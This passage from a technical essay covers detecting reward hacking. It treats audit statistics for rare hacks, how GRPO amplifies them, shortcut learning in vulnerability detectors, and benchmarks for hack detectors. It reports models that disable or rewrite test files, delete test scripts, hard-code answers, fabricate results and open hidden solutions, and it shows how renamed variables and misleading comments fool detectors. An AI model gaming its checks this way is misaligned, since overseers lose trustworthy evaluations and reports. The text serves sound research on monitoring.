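
$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a tester finds no hacks in 1,000 attempts, the hack rate is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This assumes the tester would recognise any hack that occurred.

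Training runs draw far more outputs than that. A run of 400 steps with 256 outputs each draws 102,400. A hack with a fixed probability of 1 in 100,000 then appears at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{102{,}400} \approx 0.64.$$

The audit of 1,000 attempts would have had a 1% chance of finding this hack. Putting an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on its rate would take about 300,000 attempts with no hack found, nearly three times as many attempts as the training run had.

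Attempts aren't always independent, even when nobody is training the model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory that carried over, and hid the solution where the models could find it. Models often needed several games to discover the hack, and those that had used it once were much more likely to use it again. Ten games in a row therefore count as fewer than ten independent attempts, and a tester who clears the memory before each game may never see the hack.

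### Each hack makes the next more likely

During training, the hack rate changes because hacks earn reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the effect of one GRPO step on a simplified policy that chooses among a few behaviours. The policy has a raw score for each behaviour, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. One step changes the logit of behaviour *j* by

$$\Delta\theta_j = \frac{\alpha}{G} \sum_{i \text{ shows } j} A_i.$$

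Here α is the step size, *G* is the number of outputs in the group, and the sum adds the advantages of all outputs that show behaviour *j*.

Take a task so hard that every honest attempt fails, and let *m* of the *G* outputs be hacks. The standard deviation of the rewards is then $\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{m}{G}(1 - \frac{m}{G})}$. The hack's logit rises by ασ and the logit for failing honestly drops by ασ, which gives a simple rule for the odds of a hack, $p/(1-p)$:

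$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{2\alpha\sigma}$$

With groups of 16 and α set to 1, one hack in a group multiplies the odds by 1.62. A group without hacks changes nothing, because all its rewards are equal.

Suppose a policy starts out hacking in 1 of every 10,000 outputs and is updated after each group. An audit of 1,000 outputs from the starting policy would find no hacks about 90% of the time. In training, the first hack takes 10,000 outputs on average, the next about 6,200 more and the one after that about 3,800, because each update on a hack makes the next more likely. Hacks become the majority after roughly 26,000 outputs, or about 100 steps of 256 outputs. At the original rate, 26,000 outputs would have contained two or three hacks.

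The timing of the takeover depends heavily on luck, especially on how long the first few hacks take to appear. In this model, its standard deviation is about 50 steps. It also depends on the step size, α. If α is 0.1, the takeover takes more than 800 steps on average and usually won't happen in a run of 400.

A hack spreads more slowly when the group also contains correct solutions. In the earlier median example, the lookup table had the same advantage as each correct solution. But the group had two correct solutions and only one lookup table, so by the formula, the logit for correct solutions rises by 0.32α and the lookup table's by 0.16α. The lookup table becomes more likely relative to the failed attempts but less likely relative to the correct solutions. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which compares GRPO to natural selection, similarly finds that wrong solutions become less likely as long as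 correct ones earn a higher average advantage.

### When hacks take over in experiments

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect planted harmless hacks to measure how a hack's starting frequency affects its growth. A small Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a reward for using a particular word that the prompt didn't mention.

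| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to grow, but the experiment didn't test truly rare ones. At its starting rate of 0.16%, "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times in 100 steps of 128 stories even if training had not made it more common. The starting rates are also rough. All are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that "Tuesday" turned up once in 640 stories.

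The same researchers found that the honest task affects how fast a hack spreads. When the model had to meet every writing requirement at once and almost never did, the rewarded word "silver" spread to half the outputs by step 38. When the model earned partial credit for seven requirements and could keep improving, the word took 77 steps to spread that far.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied more realistic hacks in 325 training runs on programming problems. In most of the runs, the model could pass by writing its own test function. The paper defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the outputs were hacks. A higher hack rate before training didn't necessarily mean an earlier onset. With the same starting model, the onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the tasks and the number of outputs per task. More outputs per task made the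 onset earlier, presumably because a rare hack appears sooner. Putting easy tasks first also made it earlier, perhaps because there were few honest solutions to compete with hacks on the hard tasks at the end.

Chance also made a large difference. When Deng and colleagues split ten runs of the same recipe into two groups of five, the groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average.

Their simulator, SimHack, works like a more detailed version of the update rule above. For each task, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It samples outcomes, then updates the probabilities for all tasks, because a hack rewarded on one task can spread to others. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict eight training recipes for a larger one. Its predicted median onsets were off by 11.3% on average, which was more accurate than predicting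 from five real runs of the same recipe. Task orders they chose with its help delayed the onset by 96.6% on average.

However, this forecast is for a known hack, because SimHack learns how a hack spreads from runs in which a detector has already labelled it. Like NEUZZ's network, SimHack has no examples of hacks that nobody has seen.

Models that almost never hack before reinforcement learning can also differ widely in whether they learn to hack during it. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but they could also edit the file that checked the answer. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 passing solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which were hacks. These models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement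 learning, but several learned to within 100 steps, and one ended up hacking more than 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B still didn't learn to hack.

Reward hacking can also stop and later return. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that tried to rewrite the test function from the first step, went back to solving the problems, and later rewrote the function successfully. An audit done while the models were solving the problems would have given false reassurance.

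### Estimating rare hacks by sampling from another model

If a hack is too rare to find by ordinary sampling, a tester can use importance sampling. The tester draws outputs from a modified model that hacks more often and corrects for the difference:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here $E_i$ is 1 if output $y_i$ is a hack and 0 otherwise, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities of $y_i$ under the original and modified models. Suppose the modified model produces 50 hacks in 500 outputs, and each hack is 1,000 times less likely under the original model than under the modified one. The estimate is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

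Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this method to estimate how often finished models give harmful answers. They made the modified models by shifting the original model's internal activations towards harmful output. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000, and their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times as many samples. They found that rewording a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

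The nonprofit research group EleutherAI tried to use importance sampling to detect exploits early in training. It first trained Qwen 3 models with reinforcement learning, but its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that they learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model GPT-OSS-20b directly on examples of exploits and saved snapshots during training. They estimated the exploit rate for each snapshot in four steps.

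1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, the donor, on coding questions followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between.
2. Let the donor reason before it answers, and keep the reasoning that leads to exploits.
3. Give the first few words of this reasoning to the snapshot and let it continue.
4. Weight each resulting exploit by how likely the snapshot was to start with those words, relative to the donor.

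The method's early estimates of the exploit rate were about 100 to 100,000 times too low. At the first snapshot, it gave 1 in 330 million, while ordinary sampling gave about 1 in 3,400. The estimates were roughly right only once exploits were common enough to find without the method.

The problem arose because the donor's reasoning usually planned the exploit from the start, whereas most early exploits came from reasoning that never mentioned one. Changes to the model during training didn't cause it, since the researchers froze each snapshot while they tested it. The formula is correct on average, but a limited sample can miss the most likely route to a hack, so a low estimate doesn't prove that the rate is low, even for a finished model.

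The trend was more useful than the absolute numbers. Estimates from the first few snapshots ranked all six cases in which an exploit later became common above all ten in which it didn't. But eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made them easy to tell apart from the six. Nobody has yet shown that the trend can predict whether an exploit will become common within a single reinforcement learning run.

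### What survives once training starts

For a frozen model, the 0.3% bound holds if the attempts are independent, the tasks resemble those the model will face and the tester recognises hacks. The Good-Turing method also estimates how much behaviour the tester hasn't seen, without anyone needing to know in advance what a hack looks like.

Once training starts, the most reliable calculation is the chance that a hack appears at least once. A hack can't be reinforced until it first earns a reward, so 64% is still a reasonable estimate for the hack with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The estimate is approximate because training on other behaviour can also change the hack's probability. Forecasts of how many hacks will follow are much less reliable.

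A developer can go back to auditing a frozen policy by saving snapshots and testing each one. If 1,000 attempts on each of 40 snapshots all come back clean, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the hack rate is below about 0.7% in every snapshot. This bound doesn't cover the steps between snapshots, when a hack can spread quickly. In the simplified policy with α set to 1, a hack that starts at 0.3% takes over after about 900 outputs, which is less than four steps.

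Auditing the final snapshot avoids this problem because the released model no longer changes. But finding no hacks in 1,000 attempts is still consistent with a hack rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would hack 3,000 of them.

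## Learned vulnerability detectors and the shortcuts they take

Hack detectors are recent, but researchers have been training models to find security flaws in source code for about a decade. These vulnerability detectors scored well until other researchers changed the tests and found that models could get a large part of the score from features of the data that had little to do with security. If the third premise of the argument for transfer is true, the two tasks are similar enough that hack detectors may have the same weakness.

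### From a security fix to a label

Most vulnerability detectors judge one function at a time. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) found that 88% of 81 papers from leading conferences and journals defined the task this way. Training such a detector takes thousands of labelled functions, more than experts can check by hand, so researchers usually extract labels from the histories of software projects.

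1. Collect commits (recorded changes to a project's code) that fixed a security flaw. Public vulnerability databases list many of them, and a keyword search of commit messages finds more.
2. Take every function that such a commit changed, and label the old version vulnerable.
3. Label the new versions safe, along with the functions that the commit left alone.
4. Train a model, usually a language model that has already seen a lot of code, to predict the label from the function's text.
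5. Score the model on functions held back from training, by accuracy or by F1.

F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the image viewer from the earlier sections contains this function:

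```c
void show_row(const char *src, size_t len) {
    char row[64];
    memcpy(row, src, len);
    draw(row, len);
}
```

A function copies `len` bytes into a buffer that holds 64. If `len` is larger than 64, the copy overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. A developer fixes this by adding `if (len > 64) return;` before the copy. In the same commit, the developer adjusts `load_image()` to fit the change and tidies the spacing in `open_file()`. The labelling procedure marks the old versions of all three functions as vulnerable because the commit changed them, although only the first was vulnerable.

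Such labelling mistakes are common. For *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, two researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular datasets. Only 39 of the functions from BigVul were vulnerable, compared with 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. In BigVul, almost half of the wrong labels were on functions like `load_image()`, which developers had changed only to accommodate a fix elsewhere. In Devign, just over half of the wrong labels came from commits wrongly identified as security fixes.

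Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), Ding, Fu and colleagues judged only 24% of a sample of Devign's "vulnerable" labels correct. Risse and Böhme had accepted 68 out of 100 in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023). *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) found 20% to 71% of labels inaccurate across real-world datasets, with Devign at the low end. That study also counted the labels of safe functions, which are more often right, and accepted a function as vulnerable if the function called a vulnerable one. The estimates therefore differ partly because the studies used different definitions of a vulnerable function.

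The same study found that 17% to 99% of the entries in the datasets were duplicates. If one copy of a function is in the training data and another is in the test data, the detector can classify the test copy correctly from memory. In the CVEFixes dataset, Ding and colleagues found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions had exact copies in the training data. Most researchers also split their data at random, so a model can train on the repaired version of a function and then be tested on the older, flawed version.

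### Edits that should not matter

A model trained on such data may learn a shortcut, a pattern that correlates with the label but is unrelated to the flaw. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intrusion detector whose training attacks came mostly from one part of a network. The detector may learn to recognise addresses from that part of the network instead of attacks.

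One way to look for shortcuts is to apply metamorphic testing to the detector itself. The tester edits a function without changing what it does, and the detector's verdict should stay the same. Risse and Böhme tried this on six detectors, most of them from the top of a public leaderboard. All six were language models fine-tuned on labelled functions. Their accuracy was between 63% and 69% on the Devign dataset, where calling every function safe would score about 54%.

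The researchers used eleven kinds of edit, such as renaming the function, inserting a comment or adding code that never runs. One of the eleven was to apply one of the other edits, chosen at random, to each function. On average, the edits lowered accuracy on Devign by a modest 2.5 points, but their effects varied widely. Extra white space made almost no difference. Changing the order of a function's parameters lowered accuracy by between 2.3 and 10.6 points, depending on the detector, and adding another function and a call to it lowered accuracy by up to 18.1 points.

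The usual remedy is to put edited functions in the training data. When the training edit was the same as the test edit, this restored 69% of the lost accuracy on Devign and 66% of the lost F1 on a second dataset. But when the two edits differed, the losses were 30% larger on Devign and 78% larger on the second dataset than with no edited training data. The detectors had learned to handle only the particular edit they were trained on. Training on a random mixture of edits other than the test edit recovered part of the loss, possibly because the mixture contained similar edits, such as another kind of comment.

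Risse and Böhme then ran the opposite test, changing the part of the function that should matter. Their dataset, VulnPatchPairs, pairs about 13,100 vulnerable functions from Devign with their repaired versions. A detector that labels both versions the same gets one right and one wrong, so it scores 50%. The six detectors, trained in the ordinary way, averaged 43%, so they must have got more pairs backwards (flagging the repaired function and clearing the vulnerable one) than right.

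Training on the pairs raised the average to 60%, but those detectors scored only 56% on the ordinary Devign test, compared with 66% after ordinary training. If either kind of training had taught the detectors to recognise the flaws, it should have helped with both tests.

### Names that give the answer away

Random edits can miss a shortcut that a targeted edit exposes. In Risse and Böhme's test, replacing parameter names with random ones lowered accuracy by about one point or less, so the detectors seemed not to depend on names. Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, found the same with random names, then tried names chosen to mislead the detectors. They listed the variable names most typical of vulnerable functions and of safe functions in the training data, and gave each test function names from the opposite list.

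One of their examples is a short function that allocates memory and fails to release it correctly. A detector based on the model CodeBERT gave the function a 95% probability of being vulnerable. After the researchers renamed `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, the probability fell to 23%, even though the memory leak was still there.

On BigVul, random names lowered this detector's F1 from 36% to 32%, while the five most typical names from the opposite class lowered it to 21%. Inserting calls to library functions typical of the opposite class, in blocks of code that never run, lowered F1 to 10%. Inserting random code that never runs lowered it only to 35%. Testing only random changes would have made the detector look fairly robust.

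Larger language models can read both code and comments, and *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that misleading comments can sway vulnerability detectors built on these models.

### What one function can reveal

Whether `show_row()` is dangerous depends on the rest of the program. If every caller checks the length first, no file can trigger the overflow. And even the repaired version will crash if a caller passes it an invalid pointer.

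After discarding the wrong labels, Risse and colleagues had 151 vulnerable functions. They found that a reader couldn't identify any of them as vulnerable from the function alone, usually because that depended on what another function does or which arguments the callers pass. They also took 90 functions labelled safe, and for 82 of them they could invent a program in which the function would be vulnerable. More than 90% of the functions in the study therefore can't be classified as vulnerable or safe without their context.

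To find out whether detectors could score well by using shortcuts in the datasets, the researchers trained a simple classifier that received only the number of times each word appeared in a function. Without word order, its input was the same whether a length check came before or after a copy. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares its F1, in percent, with that of the best published detector and with the score for flagging every function, which depends only on the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

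| Dataset | Best published detector | Word counts only | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 96 | 86 | 9 |
| Devign | 68 | 62 | 65 |
| DiverseVul | 48 | 11 | 10 |

On BigVul, the word counts' score of 86% is far above what flagging everything would earn, so a function's vocabulary must largely reveal its label. F1 is not very informative on Devign, because a detector can get 65% without reading any code. Accuracy is a better measure there, and the word counts reached 63%, compared with 68% for the best detector. On DiverseVul, the word counts were nearly useless, so the best detector must have used other information.

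The experiment shows that a high score on BigVul is no evidence that a detector uses anything beyond word counts. It doesn't prove that published detectors rely on them, as Risse and colleagues acknowledge. Despite the finding about context, a detector could still be useful for deciding which functions to examine first. A function that copies data without checking its length is more suspicious than one that checks, even if nobody can be certain without seeing the callers. The detector's verdicts would still sometimes be wrong for reasons that more training couldn't fix.

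### Scores after cleaning the data

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, to test how much of the earlier success was real. They kept a "vulnerable" label only if the function was the only one the security fix changed, or if the public description of the flaw pointed to it. In a manual check, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second were correct. They also removed duplicates, and they trained on older commits and tested on newer ones. PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones.

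StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68% when trained and tested on BigVul. The same detector scored 3% on PrimeVul, below the 5% that comes from flagging every function. Training on PrimeVul raised the score to 18%. Comparing 68% with 18% is fairer, because both detectors were tested on the same kind of data they were trained on, but the drop is still very large.

Accuracy is misleading here because only 695 of the 25,911 test functions are vulnerable. The detector trained on PrimeVul had an accuracy of 97.0%, while a program that always answers "safe" would get 97.3%. Ding and colleagues therefore also measured how many flaws a detector misses when it may raise false alarms on at most 0.5% of safe functions. StarCoder2 missed 90%, so a developer using it would find about 72 of the 695 flaws and have to look through up to 126 false alarms. The team tried giving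 vulnerable functions more weight in training and training the model to separate the two classes more sharply, but neither helped much.

Cleaner data can also improve training. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) retrained detectors from several papers on data without duplicates and confirmed that the original scores had been too high. But the detectors improved when first trained on a large set of bug fixes, also without duplicates. Yadav and Wilson conclude that the inflated scores don't rule out better performance. However, in *Direction for Detection*, Ristea, McFadden and colleagues (2024) surveyed 87 influential detectors and found no clear upward trend in the F1 scores that researchers reported for their own detectors on the three most popular datasets.

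### Four outcomes for each pair

PrimeVul also introduced a stricter way to count. A paired test shows the detector a vulnerable function and its repaired twin, and gives credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. PrimeVul's pairs share at least 80% of their text, so general impressions of the code are of little use. Each pair has four possible outcomes:

- **Correct:** the detector flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one.
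- **Both flagged:** it calls both versions vulnerable.
- **Both cleared:** it calls both versions safe.
- **Reversed:** it clears the vulnerable version and flags the repaired one.

StarCoder2 got 2% of the pairs correct and labeled both versions as not vulnerable in 88%. GPT-4, the strongest model in the 2024 test, got 13% correct when it reasoned step by step.

To interpret such numbers, one has to know what a detector would score without looking at the code. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, provide a null model for this purpose. It flags every function with the same probability *p*, whichever version it sees. The probabilities of the four outcomes are then

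$$\text{both flagged} = p^2, \quad \text{both cleared} = (1-p)^2, \quad \text{correct} = \text{reversed} = p(1-p).$$

The null model is equally likely to get a pair correct or reversed, because flagging only the first function has the same probability as flagging only the second. A coin flip, with *p* = 0.5, gets 25% of the pairs correct and reverses another 25%. Cichoń and Dmitruk's net score is the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs, so the null model scores zero on average at every value of *p*.

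F1 has no such correction. Half of the functions in a set of pairs are vulnerable, so the null model's precision is 1/2 and its recall is *p*, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + 2p}.$$

The null model's F1 rises with *p*, the share of functions it flags. If it flags 10% of functions, its F1 is 17%, and if it flags 90%, its F1 is 64%. In both cases it gets 9% of the pairs correct. A detector can therefore improve its F1 by flagging more functions, without getting better at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones.

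Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven large models and 61 smaller open ones. The table shows the results, in percent, for five of the large models on 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 67.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 62.8 |
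| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 52.4 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 and flags both versions of most pairs. Qwen3-Coder has the lowest F1 but gets almost as many pairs correct as GPT-5.2. Across six sets of pairs and the seven large models, F1 has a rank correlation of +0.86 with the share of pairs where a model flags both versions. Its correlation with the share of correct pairs is +0.16, which could easily be chance.

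The share of correct pairs can mislead too. The small model Qwen3-8B beats Claude Opus 4.8 by that measure, but it also reverses six times as many pairs and has a lower net score. A null model that flagged functions at random, as often as GPT-5.2 does (88% of the time), would get 10.6% of the pairs correct, about the same as GPT-5.2. But it would also reverse 10.6%, while GPT-5.2 reversed only 1.9%. So GPT-5.2 does respond to the difference between the two versions, but not very often.

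Most of the smaller models showed no clear sign of responding to the repair. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 64 gave both versions the same answer more often than the null model would at the same flagging rate. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdict. This fits most verdicts well, but the repair had some influence on the about 30 models whose net scores were clearly above zero.

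Security training made little difference. The seven models tuned for security work had net scores between −3 and +4 points. Training a detector by reinforcement learning adds another risk, because the detector can learn to game its own reward. A later section describes a case where this happened.

These scores don't measure how close the models are to perfection, because only half of the 1,000 pairs come from flaws that somebody reproduced by running the program, and the others may have wrong labels. Some pairs may also be impossible to decide without the surrounding code, and Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well human experts do on the pairs.

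### Information that the verdict does not use

A model may fail a paired test because the function's text contains no useful information, or because the model doesn't use the information in its answer. To separate these explanations, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained probes on the models' internal activations and checked whether the probe scored the vulnerable version in each pair higher. This is easier than a paired test because the probe only has to rank the two functions, without a threshold for calling one vulnerable. A random guess is right half the time.

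For six open models, the probes ranked 81% to 82% of the pairs correctly. On the same scale, the models' written verdicts scored 50% to 57%. Asking for a plain yes or no and comparing the probabilities of the two answers gave 45% to 55%.

But the probes could have used length as a shortcut. Repairs usually add code, like the length check in `show_row()`, and the repaired version was the longer one in 87.5% of the pairs. A rule that calls the shorter function vulnerable would therefore beat the probes. The researchers repeated the comparison on 564 pairs in which the two functions differed in length by less than 5%. A classifier based on word frequencies ranked 64% of these pairs correctly, while the typical probe still ranked 78% correctly, which length alone can't explain.

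On 125 pairs where the repair had removed code, the typical probe scored only 55%. The probes had evidently learned, in large part, to recognise added safety checks, which is useful for many repairs but isn't a general ability to recognise vulnerable code. The experiment also doesn't show that the models themselves use this information. Testing that would require altering the relevant activations and seeing whether the models' verdicts changed.

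### Reading a function or running the program

A good reply to these results is that a model looking for vulnerabilities doesn't have to be shown one function at a time. An agent can search the whole repository for callers of `show_row()` and notice that one of them takes the length straight from the image file. It can then create a file with a row of 5,000 bytes, open it in the viewer and see the crash. Agents with this kind of access now find many real security flaws.

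Triggering a crash confirms a flaw that the function's text alone could not. Ristea and colleagues point out that reproducing a flaw takes much more work than flagging it, but eliminates false alarms and leaves a test for checking the repair. Risse and colleagues similarly suggest that, instead of answering yes or no, a detector could produce a test that triggers the flaw. Even without running anything, a system can do better by first working out what the code is supposed to do. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a multi-agent system that does this and gets 64% of PrimeVul's test pairs correct. The best result they found for an untuned model without that step, on any published set of pairs, was about 22%.

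A low score on a paired test shows that a model can't reliably tell a flawed function from its repaired version by reading that function alone. The model may still be able to find vulnerabilities by other means. A long list of confirmed flaws doesn't show that an agent's initial judgments are accurate, because the list omits the flaws the agent missed and the suspicions it couldn't confirm. Ristea and colleagues advise against scoring detectors by the number of new vulnerabilities published from their results, because this encourages spurious reports.

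Running the program also doesn't solve the oracle problem. A missing permission check lets unauthorised users in without causing a crash, and an agent can recognise that as a flaw only if it has information about who should have access.

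## Detectors of reward hacking put to the same tests

Vulnerability detectors scored high partly because of wrong labels, duplicated functions and telltale words. Hack detectors may have the same weaknesses, which are easiest to look for in finished work, where the policy can't react to the detector. Training a policy against its detector adds further problems, which a later section covers.

### How the detectors work

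Held-out tests are extra tests that the model never sees. A solution that passes every visible test but fails a held-out one is suspect. In the median-finding task, the lookup table would fail on held-out lists.

A file-edit check compares the test files before and after the model's work and flags any change. It would miss the lookup table, which doesn't change the tests, but it would catch a model that rewrote an expected answer.

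A language-model judge reads the task and the solution, sometimes along with a record of everything the model did to produce it, and decides whether the solution is a reward hack. A classifier learns from examples of hacked and honest work, much as a vulnerability detector learns from functions labelled vulnerable or safe.

An activation probe reads the numbers that the policy computes internally as it writes. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained several probes on coding runs by the model Qwen3-8B. One of them gives every token (a word or part of a word) a score:

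$$u_i = w \cdot h_i + b$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations at token *i*, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The score for the whole solution is the average of its eight highest token scores. Suppose a solution has 600 tokens, and the ten that belong to a lookup table score 5 while the rest score 0. The average over all tokens is 0.08, but the average of the top eight is 5, so a short hack still stands out. The policy already computes these activations as it generates each token, so the probe can raise a flag before the solution is complete.

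### Three detectors on the same programs

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests, edit checks and judges on 154 difficult programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, the visible tests and the script that ran them, all of which it could edit. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They ran three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. A person then reviewed the flagged runs.

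Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Seven were hacks. Three were heuristics, which work on many inputs without solving the problem in general (for example, by always answering 0 for large inputs). The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

The held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. Three heuristics from Claude Code passed every visible and held-out test. Some of its hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so they looked like ordinary failures. Held-out tests added little because they came from the same pool as the visible ones and had the same gaps. In the median task, the function that sorts the list and takes the middle element passes any number of held-out tests if they all use lists of odd length.

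The edit check flagged only Gemini CLI, which deleted the test script in about five runs after its solution had passed. It also changed the script once, although the solution it submitted was correct. Gabor and colleagues count the change as a hack and the deletions as merely undesirable.

The judges did best. They saw the problem and the final code for each of 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were hacks. The table shows how many mistakes five of the judges made. A problem is ambiguous if its tests reject some correct answers or contain an error.

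| Judge | False alarms, clear problems | Missed hacks, clear problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Missed hacks, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Two judges made no mistakes on the clear problems, but only about four of the 12 hacks were on those problems, so this is only weak evidence that the judges rarely miss hacks. The researchers also assumed that nearly all unflagged runs were honest. A hack that every detector missed would count as honest work, so the true miss rates could be higher.

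### Environments with known hacks

Engineers sometimes plant bugs in a program to measure how many a fuzzer misses. Several research groups have done the equivalent for reward hacking by building environments where a program can determine with certainty whether a model hacked.

In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task from Khalifa and colleagues, a run is a hack if the model's copy of the test file accepts the answer and a separate, exact check rejects it. Two of the trained Qwen models hacked in different ways. The one with 7 billion parameters disabled the verification function in the test file in nearly all of its hacks. The one with 3 billion parameters never edited the test file and instead changed the target number in the solution file. An edit check limited to the test file would catch almost every hack by the larger model and none by the smaller one.

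The hacks changed form again when Khalifa and colleagues gave their trained models ordinary coding problems. The models copied expected answers from the visible tests into their code, which an edit check can't detect, so the researchers used a judge instead. The judge's agreement with human labels ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* places text games inside a mock file system with four kinds of planted hack. A model can open a hidden file that contains the solution, exploit a bug in the game's source code, read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what its opponent reads. The software that carries out the model's actions records each hack. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of its runs, while Grok 4.1 Fast opened the solution in 56% and exploited the bug in 32%. How often a model uses one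 planted hack is therefore a poor guide to how often it uses another. The labels also depend on the convention that opening the solution file counts as a hack even if the model never uses what it reads.

A third approach makes honest success impossible. According to Gabor and colleagues, ImpossibleBench alters the tests of existing coding problems so that they contradict the task or each other. Any solution that passes must be a hack. The method misses failed attempts to hack, and it counts agents as hacking when they correct a wrong test. The instructions forbid such edits, but many developers would welcome them.

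All three environments could provide reliable labels for scoring judges and probes. Their published results mostly concern how often models hack, so using the environments to compare detectors is still largely a proposal.

### From planted hacks to natural ones

Planted hacks are useful because natural ones can be scarce. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), agents that carry out machine-learning research rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it. The few hacks were mostly of familiar kinds, such as making up results or reporting only the best random seed. To build the HackBench benchmark, the researchers inserted commands for other hacks into existing records of agents' work. HackBench contains 128 records with planted hacks and 41 with natural ones. Planted hacks may be easier to spot because nothing in the agent's earlier work leads up to them, so researchers should report a detector's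 scores on the two groups separately.

The best evidence that detectors still work when the prompt no longer permits shortcuts comes from Jiang and colleagues. They collected most of their data with prompts that permitted shortcuts, because Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs under a neutral prompt. On new runs without the permission, their detectors had an AUC between 0.96 and 1.00. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run, so 0.5 is chance. However, the new runs used the same model and type of problem as the training data.

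Results vary more between datasets. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets and tested six language models as judges on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The best judge was 93% accurate. Four of the stronger judges were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long runs with tools than on the others, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also differ in their tasks, types of hack and labels, so the length of the runs may not be the cause.

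TRACE, one of the two harder datasets, comes from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its 517 coding sessions, 268 with hacks and 249 without, and three software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single sessions and 63% when it could compare several. These scores average two F1 values, one for hacked sessions and one for honest ones. A coin flip would score about 50% on a dataset with this balance, so GPT-5.2 did worse than chance on single sessions.

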